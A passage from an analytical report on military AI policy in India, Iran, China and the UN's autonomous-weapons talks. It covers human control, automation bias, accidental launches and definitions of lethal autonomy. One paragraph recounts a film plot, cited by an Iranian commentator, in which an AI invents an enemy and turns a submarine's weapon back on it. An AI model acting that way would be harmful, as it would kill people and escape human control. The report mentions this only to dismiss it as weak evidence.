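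There is little public evidence of how the armed forces use ETAI. The Government of India's *UNSG Submission*, sent to the UN in 2025, states that India "is developing" the framework, although Chauhan had already launched it. In October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told a UN committee that India "has developed" it, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). DRDO may have revised the text between the two statements, or the diplomats may have chosen their tenses carelessly. None of these statements names a system that has passed or failed the evaluation.

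DRDO promised to play a key role in putting the framework into practice, but it also builds some of the AI that would be evaluated under it, including surveillance systems for the border. The Pentagon, by contrast, has a testing office separate from its developers, though cuts in 2025 weakened it.

### A comparison with NATO's principles

Human control is not one of the five principles, and the launch statement does not mention it. The guidelines might cover it under safety, by requiring a stop function, or under transparency, by requiring outputs that an operator can understand, but the statement lists neither measure. The omission is clearer when the five principles are compared with the six that NATO adopted in 2021.

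| NATO principle | Closest ETAI principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | None | NATO members promise to follow national and international law |
| Responsibility and accountability | None | NATO requires clear human responsibility |
| Explainability and traceability | Transparency | Close in subject; NATO's text also mentions review methods and procedures |
| Reliability | Reliability and robustness; safety and security | NATO ties testing to a well-defined use, over the system's whole life |
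| Governability | None | NATO wants people to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off |
| Bias mitigation | Fairness | NATO's wording covers any unintended bias, including bias in data |
| None | Privacy | NATO has no separate principle |

The ETAI and NATO lists agree on the qualities of good software, but ETAI has no principle on the duties of the people around the software. NATO covers those duties in its text on responsibility. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, quotes the core of that text as "clear human responsibility shall apply".

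ETAI and NATO's principles differ partly because they serve different purposes. ETAI gives developers and evaluators a way to assess a product, and laboratory tests can't show whether an officer will accept responsibility. NATO's principles are promises by governments. ETAI may also be more useful to an engineer because it specifies criteria and measures, while NATO leaves each ally to turn its principles into rules.

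This explanation works less well for governability, because engineers can test whether a drone stops when ordered, how quickly it stops, and what it does if jamming blocks the order. If ETAI's unpublicised criteria include such tests, the gap is only in the headline list. If they don't, a weapon could score well on all five principles and still be impossible to recall.

### Human judgement elsewhere in Indian policy

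In an 11-paragraph submission to the UN in 2025, India's government accepted that international humanitarian law applies fully to military AI, and called human judgement and oversight "essential" for reducing risks and obeying that law. It also argued that AI could improve compliance with the law, and that governments should regulate how armies use AI rather than the technology itself.

The submission describes ETAI three paragraphs later but does not connect the two. An obvious way to connect them would be to test the operator and the machine together and measure how often the operator notices a wrong output. The submission also refers to "risks" in general terms, without mentioning accidents, escalation or nuclear weapons.

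A newer policy for the three services comes closer to including human oversight in military planning. *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, March 2026) reports that the policy, from HQ IDS, formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons and drone swarms while retaining "meaningful human oversight". Oversight is a looser term than control, because a person can oversee a swarm without being able to stop it. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, by Bose, reviews what appears to be the same policy. Bose praises its attention to accountability and humanitarian norms, but wants more on adversarial attacks, legal responsibility and escalation. He is a research intern and the review is short, so it is a rough guide to the policy's contents.

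Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, a deputy chief of the army staff, told an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that India must establish human control "not as a slogan, but as law", according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. The law would sort military functions into those that AI may assist with, those on which it may make recommendations, and those that people must always decide. The Russian colonel of justice Glukhov proposed a similar list in 2022.

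Air defence would be a hard case for Singhal's law. Software could assist by filtering noise from a radar picture and recommending which aircraft to engage first. But if the law reserved every decision to fire for a person, India would have to give up any fully automatic mode on its missile batteries and would lose some protection against a large attack. It is unclear from the report of his speech whether he would allow such a mode.

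Singhal also wanted the army to certify AI as strictly as it certifies weapons and to let testers attack it. He warned that a model trained on clear satellite images will fail on a battlefield with smoke, grainy images and deception. He spoke 16 months after ETAI's launch but described such testing as something India still needed, which is weak evidence that the framework had not become routine.

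Gowri (2025), who works at an air-power institute in Delhi, finds in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* that Indian defence AI has councils, agencies and principles but no explicit, enforceable rules. Organisations rely on their own internal practices and face no statutory penalty for ignoring the principles. Her criticism will matter more as the armed forces buy more software. In October 2026 HQ IDS signed an agreement with the Indian AI company Sarvam that includes decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026).

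### The officer who trusts a reliable machine

Much of the fuller Indian discussion appears in publications from research institutes close to the armed services. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, counts these among the important sources for piecing together official thinking. *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* (Shaw, 2026), written for CENJOWS, a joint-warfare institute in Delhi, contains the most direct criticism of ETAI. Shaw objects that ETAI includes guidance for DRDO on how to build a system but none for "the major in the field" on how to doubt it, since an officer may trust even a reliable system too much.

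A more accurate program could make an air-defence battery more dangerous if the officer supervising it becomes less wary. Suppose the program classifies 1,000 aircraft a month with 95% accuracy. It makes 50 mistakes, and a wary officer catches 45 of them, so five get through. Engineers then raise its accuracy to 99%, which leaves ten mistakes. If the officer has come to trust the program and now catches only two, eight get through. Fewer mistakes get through than before only if the officer still catches more than half of the ten.

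Shaw may be judging ETAI partly by its publicity. His endnotes for the main criticism cite only the government's press release, so he has not shown that the guidelines neglect the operator. Some of his other evidence is also weak. He argues that lack of oxygen makes soldiers in the Himalayas more likely to trust a machine, but the study he cites for altitude's effect on thinking is about carrying loads. For the army's AI plans, he relies on a website that coaches candidates for civil service exams.

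Shaw is more convincing on incentives. A commander may find it easier to defend following the software than overriding it, so Shaw wants the law to protect anyone who overrides AI on reasonable grounds, even if the result is bad. This protection is broader than the one Glukhov proposed.

Shaw also proposes simulators that show operators false AI outputs and give them marks for catching the errors. Before firing in high-stakes cases, an operator would have to look for one piece of evidence against the machine's conclusion. This rule suits an analyst studying satellite pictures, but it fits badly with Shaw's own example of a crisis with Pakistan. The radar of a Russian-made S-400 air-defence system classifies an object as a cruise missile, and the operator has nine seconds to authorise a shot. The object turns out to be a civilian drone or an Indian fighter with a faulty transponder. Shaw accepts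 that when a machine works faster than a person can think, the person is only a failsafe and designers must build in other safeguards.

Shaw calls this danger "automation-induced escalation", but the aircraft in his example is an Indian fighter, and shooting it down would be a tragedy for India rather than an attack on Pakistan. The example would show escalation if the aircraft were Pakistani, which is quite possible because the missile can reach 400 kilometres. Shaw compares his example to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 by the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, which killed 290 civilians. He also cites a friendly-fire case from February 2019, when an Indian air-defence unit shot down an Indian helicopter at Budgam in Kashmir during a confrontation with Pakistan. He concedes that this was not strictly an AI failure and blames identification procedures and a crew that saw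 what it expected.

Operators can also have too many options to review properly. A retired air vice marshal, writing for CAPSS (2026), describes an American system that generates 3,000 targeting options a day. He concludes that human approval becomes a procedural formality and attributes this to automation bias, but the number of options explains much of it. Even a sceptical operator, working alone around the clock, would have only 29 seconds for each option. With fifty people on duty at all times, each would have 24 minutes per option, and if they still approved everything, automation bias would be the better explanation.

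Indian writers disagree about where this should lead. Gowri wants to keep people in the loop at first. As confidence in the systems grows, she expects people to move on to the loop, where they would supervise and intervene only when necessary, and eventually out of it. Systems would be assessed repeatedly after entering service. She sees this progression as a way to ensure responsible use, but her source for it is an article on automated data governance, a field where software errors don't lead to missile launches.

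Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) treats almost the same sequence as a danger. It uses the term "autonomy cascade" for a process in which armies automate one task after another until people are out of the loop where oversight is needed. In Gowri's version, somebody judges that the system is ready before each step, whereas a cascade can happen without that judgement because each step looks small. According to Security Risks, an Indian defence website, AI may need years or even decades before armies can rely on it for both decision and action.

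Other officers want to use AI despite its faults. In *AI Enabled Planning and Execution of Multi Domain Operations*, Kodikar (2026), a serving colonel, lists hallucinations (confident false statements), opacity and a lack of true reasoning, but still examines how AI could plan operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The criticism of AI's reasoning is now the most outdated of the three because models have improved quickly, but a planner still needs to know when a fluent answer is false.

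### Lessons from May 2025

In May 2025, after a militant attack in Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan in a campaign it called Operation Sindoor, and the two countries exchanged drones and missiles for four days. Shaw promises lessons from the operation but does not analyse any engagement. In *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, Sareen discusses Indian systems, from autonomous drones to software that predicts supply needs, mainly as sources of battlefield advantage.

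The Excelsior's *AI in defence* (2026) argues that India should adopt what worked there and in Ukraine. It describes drones that engage targets using a preloaded program and cannot be jammed because they emit no signals. Like the Russian Molniya without a control antenna, such a drone also cannot receive an order to stop. Indian attention has since turned partly to the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Pradhan's *The First AI War* (2026) calls that campaign a watershed and treats military autonomy as a dilemma.

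Some Indian writers welcome the speed of AI. NDTV's *'AI-Enabled' Soldiers?*, an opinion piece about a possible crisis with China and Pakistan, argues that AI compresses hours of deliberation into seconds of machine-assisted judgement, and calls this "the difference between survival and defeat".

### Pakistan's argument about time

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves less time for diplomacy and de-escalation. He also said that in May 2025, for the first time, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads against another.

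Both descriptions help Pakistan's argument. India's Harop drones, which circle before diving onto a target, normally have an operator who can call off the attack, so "autonomous" may be too strong. India treats its BrahMos cruise missile as a conventional weapon, but Pakistani commanders have to consider that an incoming one might carry a nuclear warhead. In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said they had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos flying towards an air base in Rawalpindi was nuclear-armed.

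The missile's speed caused that shortage of time, which AI could in principle ease. If a missile flies for four minutes and staff need three to identify it, their leaders have one minute left to decide. Software that identifies it in 30 seconds would leave them three and a half minutes. Pakistan's worry still holds, however, because a nuclear and a conventional missile of the same type look alike on radar, so processing the radar data faster would not show which kind was coming.

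AI does more harm to stability if it speeds up the other side's response. After an accident, the country responsible must notice it, contact the other side and persuade it that nobody ordered an attack. Suppose Indian officers need ten minutes to work out what has happened and another five to reach Pakistani commanders by hotline. The call comes in time if Pakistan needs half an hour to organise a military response, but not if automated planning cuts that to ten minutes. Pakistan could deliberately wait, but its leaders may not dare to if they think India's first missiles are aimed at Pakistan's nuclear forces.

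Pakistan has other reasons to make the argument, although the problem of short flight times is real regardless. It has smaller conventional forces than India and would gain from limits on weapons that India can more easily afford. It wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas India prefers flexible, voluntary commitments, as MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* explains. Pakistan's air force has had its own AI centre since 2020, so Asif's warning also applies to Pakistani systems.

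### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed near Mian Channu in Punjab province, 124 kilometres inside the country. According to Pakistan's military, the missile took off near Sirsa in northern India, turned towards Pakistan in mid-flight and spent 3 minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody, but Pakistan complained that it had endangered passenger aircraft.

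| Question | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the launch? | In March, a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August, three officers who had departed from standard procedures | It doubted the first explanation and asked whether the armed forces had really been in control of the missile |
| When did India explain it? | In a public statement two days later, which expressed deep regret | Too late; India should have informed Pakistan immediately |
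| Who should investigate? | An Indian court of inquiry, after which the air force dismissed the three officers | Both countries together; it rejected India's attempt to close the matter |

India's first explanation blamed equipment and its second blamed people, though both could be true, because careless maintenance can cause a technical fault. Air force papers in a later court case reportedly described live missiles still connected to their launcher's electrical junction box. Pakistan also asked why the missile had not destroyed itself when it went off course, and India did not publicly explain this in detail.

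Pakistan did not retaliate. Its air force had tracked the missile, which was alone and hit nothing of military value, and the two countries were not in a crisis. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the missile system was safe and reliable, and that the government would review its procedures for operating, maintaining and inspecting such weapons.

Neither government mentioned AI in its public explanation of the launch. Shaw, who discusses accidents and near misses from 1983 to 2019, does not mention the launch. It would have been a poor example of automation bias, because the inquiry blamed the officers for disregarding procedures rather than for trusting a machine.

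## Iranian statements on military AI

The public record on military AI is much thinner for Iran than for China, Russia or India. It consists mainly of commanders' speeches, state media reports and one detailed submission to the UN, with little published doctrine. Much of it concerns the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which operates parallel to the regular army, controls the main missile arsenal and arms allied militias abroad. Lisman (2021) worked from Persian-language material in *Iran's Bet on Autonomous Weapons* and found the IRGC even more secretive than the army about its development work.

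The speeches are also poor evidence of what Iran can do, though they are better evidence of what commanders want the public and their enemies to believe. Lisman recalls that in 2020 a minister shared a picture of a child's astronaut costume as an innovation of the national space agency.

### Six points for the UN

The UN General Assembly had asked governments for their views on military AI, particularly in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025 Iran answered in six short points:

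1. AI will change the arms industry and affect international security. Governments cannot leave it unregulated, and only states should have the authority to regulate it.
2. AI should have exclusively peaceful uses, although armed forces can "peacefully benefit" from it too.
3. The digital divide between countries must not become an "AI Divide", so the UN should make the rules by consensus.
4. It is premature to assert that existing international law, including humanitarian law, applies fully to AI.
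5. Binding agreements are better than norms or political declarations.
6. UN texts should replace "responsible application" with "peaceful application", because "responsible" is too abstract and invites political misuse.

The risks on this list are mostly about unequal access and unfair rules. Iran blames no country by name. Its complaints about "exclusivist" national approaches and double standards would fit American sanctions, but it does not make that connection explicitly. It also does not mention human control, accidents or escalation. This is partly because the UN's request steered governments away from autonomous weapons. But planning software raises the same problems, and India mentioned human judgement in its submission that year.

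On access to technology, Iran asks for "equitable AI development for all" and enough flexibility for the industry to flourish, but nothing as specific as the right to buy advanced chips. According to the security company Recorded Future, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei urged Iranians in August 2024 to master the deeper layers of AI and warned that a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might one day restrict its use. Iran's first and third points offer some protection against such a body, because states would keep the power to regulate and, under consensus, any state could block a rule it disliked.

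The proposed change from "responsible" to "peaceful" would lose something useful, because "responsible" at least raises the question of how people build and use a system, while "peaceful" describes its purpose. An air-defence battery that protects a city can still shoot down an airliner, even though most governments would call its purpose peaceful.

### What commanders promise at home

At home, Iranian commanders present AI as a source of strength. In January 2025 Hossein Salami, then head of the IRGC, said that with AI "we have developed technology to strike targets without harming innocents", as reported in Iran International's *Iran using AI for precise missile strikes, says IRGC chief*. Better guidance helps if the danger to civilians comes from missiles that miss. It doesn't protect people living beside a target if the blast is large enough to reach them, and if planners have chosen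 the wrong building, a more accurate missile is more likely to destroy it.

On 17 December 2025 Major General Abdolrahim Mousavi, the chief of the General Staff, warned that technology would largely shape future wars and that neglecting it could have irreversible consequences. IMNA's *Iran Reorients Military Doctrine Toward AI, Unmanned Systems* quotes other commanders who also worried about having too little AI. Amir Hatami, the army's commander-in-chief, feared falling behind. Alireza Tangsiri, who led the IRGC's navy, thought future naval missions would be impossible without intelligent and autonomous systems.

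In January 2021, Brigadier General Mohammad Hassan Nami, a former communications minister, claimed that Iran would have fully autonomous systems on the battlefield by 2024. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* compares several later claims with what Iran used after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026.

| Claim | What followed |
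|---|---|
| Nami, 2021: fully autonomous systems in battle by 2024 | No independent confirmation by mid-2026 |
| Tangsiri, 2023: unmanned boats that use AI to attack a chosen target and return | An explosive boat hit a tanker on 1 March 2026, but remote control or a preset route would explain it |
| Salami and others, 2023–2025: missiles guided by AI | IRGC statements about its wartime strikes credited speed, mass and manoeuvre |
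| Iranian publicity: the Arash-2 drone navigates by AI | The army said it struck an Israeli airport on 21 March 2026; neither the strike nor the AI has outside confirmation |

The forecast therefore looks wrong, or at least early. The evidence against it is incomplete, because Iran shut down its internet for 88 days and investigators have published little about the wreckage of Iranian drones. The clearest case of AI in an Iranian design comes from Ukraine, where specialists examined a Russian version of the Shahed drone in June 2025 and found an Nvidia computer and a thermal camera for identifying targets. Recorded Future considers it plausible that Russia has since passed such equipment to Iran.

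Much also depends on what Nami meant by "fully autonomous". The Arash-2 can reportedly find and home in on enemy radar signals. If it does so without an operator choosing the radar, it is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, but Israel was already selling such a drone in the 1990s. Missiles that lock on to moving targets are a smaller step towards autonomy, and the IRGC has also said that its drones can fire these, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*.

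### Malfunction, false targets and lost links

None of the remarks by Salami, Mousavi, Hatami, Tangsiri or Nami quoted above deals with malfunctions, false targets or how to recall a drone that has lost its link. Generals in any country seldom say much about a new weapon's faults in speeches, so speeches are a poor source of information on these problems.

Professional journals would be a better place to look for Iranian writing about losing control of AI. Lisman describes a 2018 article from the armed forces' defence university on the benefits of directing many weapons through one intelligent system, and a 2019 article in an army-linked journal on connecting the air force's data. Other authors considered air defences that could act without human input. Lisman concludes that Iranian forces wanted to field AI-guided weapons as soon as they could, even crude and unreliable ones. He describes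 no article about failure or recall, but he was writing in 2021 and discusses only a handful of articles in detail.

He found little legal debate either. Iran's leading journal of international law had published one article on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law. A journal of Islamic law had published work on who pays when an autonomous robot causes damage, but it did not cover robots designed to cause damage. In 2018 the news agency Fars published a translation of an essay by the American writer Michael Klare that warned against removing people from nuclear command.

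In January 2020 an IRGC air-defence crew misidentified a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had failed to realign its radar after moving, which made the airliner appear to approach from the wrong direction. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without approval. The IRGC said he had ten seconds to decide and mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile.

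Lisman suggests that decision-making algorithms might help Iran avoid such errors if they were good enough. A program that received the same false bearing from the misaligned radar could make the same mistake sooner. It would have done better than the crew if it had compared the radar track with civilian flight data and detected the discrepancy. When the IRGC's navy exercised in December 2025, state media promoted AI that could identify targets "in a fraction of the time" under electronic attack. Faster identification would address the ten-second limit but would not correct a false bearing.

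Drones were hard to recall even before they used AI. The crew of an ordinary Shahed enters its coordinates before launch and usually cannot call it back, but does know where it is going. In 2021 the Iranian army displayed a large "mother" drone with several small attack drones. According to Tasnim, a news agency linked to the IRGC, the drones could work under ground control or use AI with information stored in the mother drone. The stored information would let the swarm keep operating under jamming, but the swarm would then be as hard to recall as Russia's unsteered drones. If the small drones searched for targets themselves, their commander would also not know where they would strike. Lisman also warned Iran's opponents that jamming such systems might make them malfunction unpredictably.

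Iranian civilians have been somewhat more open about weaknesses. Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told The National that Iranian developers end up with "smuggled chips and second-tier solutions", which make their projects less reliable. He was describing Iranian AI in general, but the armed forces face the same sanctions.

Hasan Abbasi goes further in a discussion published by Zangeneh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Governance in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. He worries about algorithms whose decisions nobody can understand, and about AI taking over command of the battlefield. He cites the *Mission: Impossible* films as evidence of the second danger. In them, an AI invents an enemy, gets a submarine to fire at it and turns the weapon back on the submarine. The films illustrate a false target and a weapon that nobody can recall, but they don't show that either is likely.

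The remedies proposed in that discussion are an AI ministry, an independent AI force and an Islamic "artificial intellect" in place of imitations of Western AI. Kazim Fouladi, the other guest, argues that controlling something strips it of its own authority. The two men would control only things without a will of their own and offer people guidance instead. That principle would put a drone firmly under human control, but engineers would still have to work out how to maintain that control.

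### The enemy's AI in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and killed Khamenei. After a month they had struck 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps choose targets and weapons.

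Iranian officials have not denied that AI worked for individual strikes. Brigadier General Hossein Mohebbi, the IRGC's spokesman, said in August that AI and the networks around it had cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from minutes to seconds. He also said that Iran had "fought technologically", according to Sputnik Iran. Two weeks earlier, in Press TV's *AI failed in enemy’s war against Iran* (2026), he had said that American technology could not overcome Iran's institutions and national resolve. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran had thwarted enemy calculations based partly on AI data, according to Hiru News' *Iran president says US, Israel used AI in attacks*.

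Mohebbi's two statements are compatible, because an army can find targets quickly and still misjudge whether a state will collapse. Pezeshkian's claim needs more support, because even without any help from software, leaders have often expected an enemy to collapse.

Shafaq News' *US-Israeli AI advantage has not translated into strategic victory against Iran* (2026) summarises the fullest version of the argument, which Tasnim made in April. Tasnim argued that AI cannot determine whether escalation serves a commander's purpose, or whether an attack will deter the enemy or harden it. Precise live data may also give the commander an "illusion of control", making him too confident that he can manage a war whose politics and psychology remain out of reach. Sun and Li gave a similar warning in the *PLA Daily* about a "God's-eye view", though they were more worried about an enemy planting false data.

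Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, made much the same point to O'Connor in November, saying that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His agreement is not entirely independent, because Tasnim had drawn on discussions at Carnegie.

Tasnim exempts Iran from the criticism, crediting its leaders with "natural intelligence" and with avoiding uncontrolled escalation. Yet in March the UN Human Rights Council condemned by consensus Iran's "egregious attacks" on its Gulf neighbours, according to an AFP report on Space War, and in late November Iran was still striking American forces and oil tankers. Iran may have made each of those attacks deliberately, but that would mean only that it controlled its own part in the escalation, not that it controlled the war.

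In the war's worst known targeting error, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, next to an IRGC facility, on the first day and killed at least 175 people. Critics quickly suspected AI, but former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, had said that a human always makes the final decision to strike. By then his forces had made 5,500 strikes in 11 days, but that total doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school.

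In The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026), two academics at Amir Kabir University in Tehran discuss the problem more carefully than the commanders do. Ali Mahdi warns that algorithms can mistake civilian buildings for military ones. Shariatmadar Rahmati accepts that analysts make the final decision, but thinks the machine's speed can push them into grave mistakes unless oversight is strict. These warnings about false targets and deference to machines concern the enemy's systems.

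### Whether the war changed Iranian writing

During the fighting, the IRGC and the joint military headquarters mentioned AI only as a target, according to Recorded Future. They threatened Western technology companies and data centres in the Gulf, and Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) reports that Iran struck AI infrastructure there.

State media were promoting military AI again by August, when Press TV's *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026) described its spread through missile guidance, drone swarms and air defence. In September, Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026) reported a warning about AI in warfare and the risk of tyranny. In October, Khamenei's successor called for greater use of AI, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026).

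The war seems to have sharpened Iranian writers' criticism of their enemies' AI without making Iran's leaders less keen to have their own. This judgement rests on a small number of statements, and officers may be drawing other lessons in private. Tasnim's reasoning implies that Iranian commanders would be susceptible to the same illusion of control if they acquired the same tools.

### Who must answer for a failure

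In its UN submission, Iran says states have the authority to regulate AI but does not say who is accountable when a system fails. US Directive 3000.09 is more specific. It sets rules on approval and testing, and requires those who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but it does not establish who should be punished after an accident.

The directive might not have applied to the Minab strike. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, identified the missile as an American Tomahawk, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). A Tomahawk flies to a target that planners have chosen, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether the directive covers planning software. If the directive did not apply, responsibility would have to be decided under the ordinary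 law of war.

This makes Iran's fourth point awkward. Iran had told the UN that it was premature to apply humanitarian and human rights law fully to AI. A year later, it joined China and Cuba in requesting an urgent Human Rights Council debate on the strike. If AI did help to select the school, an American lawyer could cite Iran's earlier statement against it. Iran could reply that the law binds the people who ordered the attack, whatever software they used. This is a good answer, but it also applies to most of the military AI whose legal status Iran had called unsettled.

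In practice, Iran has held the people nearest the weapon responsible. In 2023 a military court sentenced ten men over the downing of the Ukrainian airliner and gave the longest term to the commander of the missile battery. Victims' families objected that more senior officers had escaped. Responsibility would be even harder to establish for an attack by a drone that Iran had supplied to a militia. Lisman expected that the militia could claim the attack as its own, and that investigators would struggle to trace the drone's code to the Iranians who wrote it.

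## China, Russia, India and Iran in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed whether governments should agree in advance on how far a weapon may act without human involvement. In the shooting down of the Ukrainian airliner, an Iranian court could assign blame only after people had died.

### How one state can stop the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework convention, adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The specific rules are in five protocols, each on one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The newest, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after a war.

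The 128 parties decide by consensus, without voting. The chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the proposal adopted. Any delegation can therefore block a proposal, but it must object in front of the others. Delegates usually weaken a text until the last objector is willing to stay silent.

The consensus rule has kept the main military powers in the talks. Governments frustrated by it negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Iran have joined neither. Iran has not joined the CCW either, so it attends as an observer, can't block a decision, and would not be bound by a new protocol.

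### What replaced "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked how much control would count. "Meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to, like the colonel who approves 240 strikes in a shift. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be accountable for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it.

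The United States never liked the phrase, and Russia objects that international law does not define it, so diplomats looked for other words. In 2023 the CCW states told an expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary guideline, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could work on the same draft.

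By December 2025 the draft, CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters because states are already bound by existing law but can decline new obligations.

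The text the group adopted on 4 September 2026 refers to "control and human judgment". The older wording put "human" before both nouns, but now it describes only the judgment, so the control could be exercised by a machine. Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. The following week, Italy said people exercise the control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sends a drone with no antenna into a district he has chosen could call that indirect control.

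The agreed text also describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which the group had failed to settle for years. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. Anduril's Altius drone would probably count, even though its users reportedly choose each target themselves.

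He also dealt with a problem that the American definitions leave open. The description covers a weapon if people have chosen only a class of targets and the machine picks among them, but not if people have chosen a specific group, such as a particular formation. It therefore covers drones that find their assigned tank formation gone and hunt for other tanks nearby.

Several governments complained about what the group had removed to reach agreement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil objected that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, although every earlier draft had. Norway regretted the removal of a requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. France wanted more work on how a system may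 alter its own instructions.

These losses bear directly on loss of control, because commanders have less control over weapons they cannot predict. A more favourable account came from In den Bosch, who told the same meeting that the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement preserves part of the idea of predictability, but it is easier to satisfy than a rule that the weapon must behave predictably.

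### China's five traits

China set out its own test in a position paper for the expert group in 2018 and repeated it in a working paper in 2022. The later paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

- it is lethal, with enough explosive or other means to kill;
- it is fully autonomous, with no human intervention or control during the whole task;
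- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it is indiscriminate, and kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
- it evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond human expectations.

The last trait comes closest to describing the machine that worried Rong and Hu in the *PLA Daily*. An acceptable weapon, by contrast, can be highly autonomous but always remains under human control. People can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the law of war.

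Three examples make the test easier to judge. The first is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. Its operator watches through a camera and can recall it. The second is an old-fashioned sea mine that explodes when a ship touches it. The third is an imaginary swarm that nobody supervises. It learns new tactics in flight, and a timer shuts it down after an hour.

| Trait | Loitering munition | Sea mine | Learning swarm |
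|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | No | Yes, once a crew has laid it | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No, while the radio link works | Yes, short of finding and destroying it | Arguably not, because of the timer |
| Indiscriminate | No, it looks for one type of vehicle | Yes, it explodes against any ship | No, at least at launch |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | Yes |
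| Total | 1 | 4 | 3 |

If a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, the test forbids only one of the 32 possible combinations of traits, and all three weapons remain legal. The mine comes closest to having all five, although it contains no AI. If any one trait is enough, the test forbids 31 of the 32 combinations. All three weapons are then unacceptable, but so is a rifle, because it is lethal.

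China's wording lists what unacceptable weapons "should include", which suggests the first reading, that a weapon must have all five traits to be banned. On that reading, a ban on use would add nothing to existing law, because the fourth trait is being indiscriminate by nature, and the law of war already forbids such weapons. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits anyway, because it might attack its own side and nobody could stop it. China also made clear in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of these weapons rather than their development.

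A more useful reading would ban only weapons that have the first two traits and at least one of the other three, which covers seven of the 32 combinations. It would ban the mine and the swarm but not the loitering munition. Nothing in China's papers shows that China would accept this reading. The ban would also need an exception for navies that still rely on mines, which older treaties regulate separately.

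Jamming is a problem even for this version. When an enemy cuts the radio link, operators can no longer supervise or recall the munition. It is then fully autonomous and impossible to terminate, so a drone that was legal at launch becomes unacceptable mid-flight. A treaty would have to specify whether a weapon is judged at launch or under the worst conditions its users should expect. The September text avoids the problem by using the system's capabilities as the test.

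China's two categories also leave out many weapons. The jammed munition isn't acceptable, since nobody can suspend it, but it lacks two of the traits that would make it unacceptable. The self-assigning units that Zhang Long and colleagues praised in the *PLA Daily* follow rules of engagement, so they are not indiscriminate. They would probably also fit neither category, and a strict version of China's ban would not cover them.

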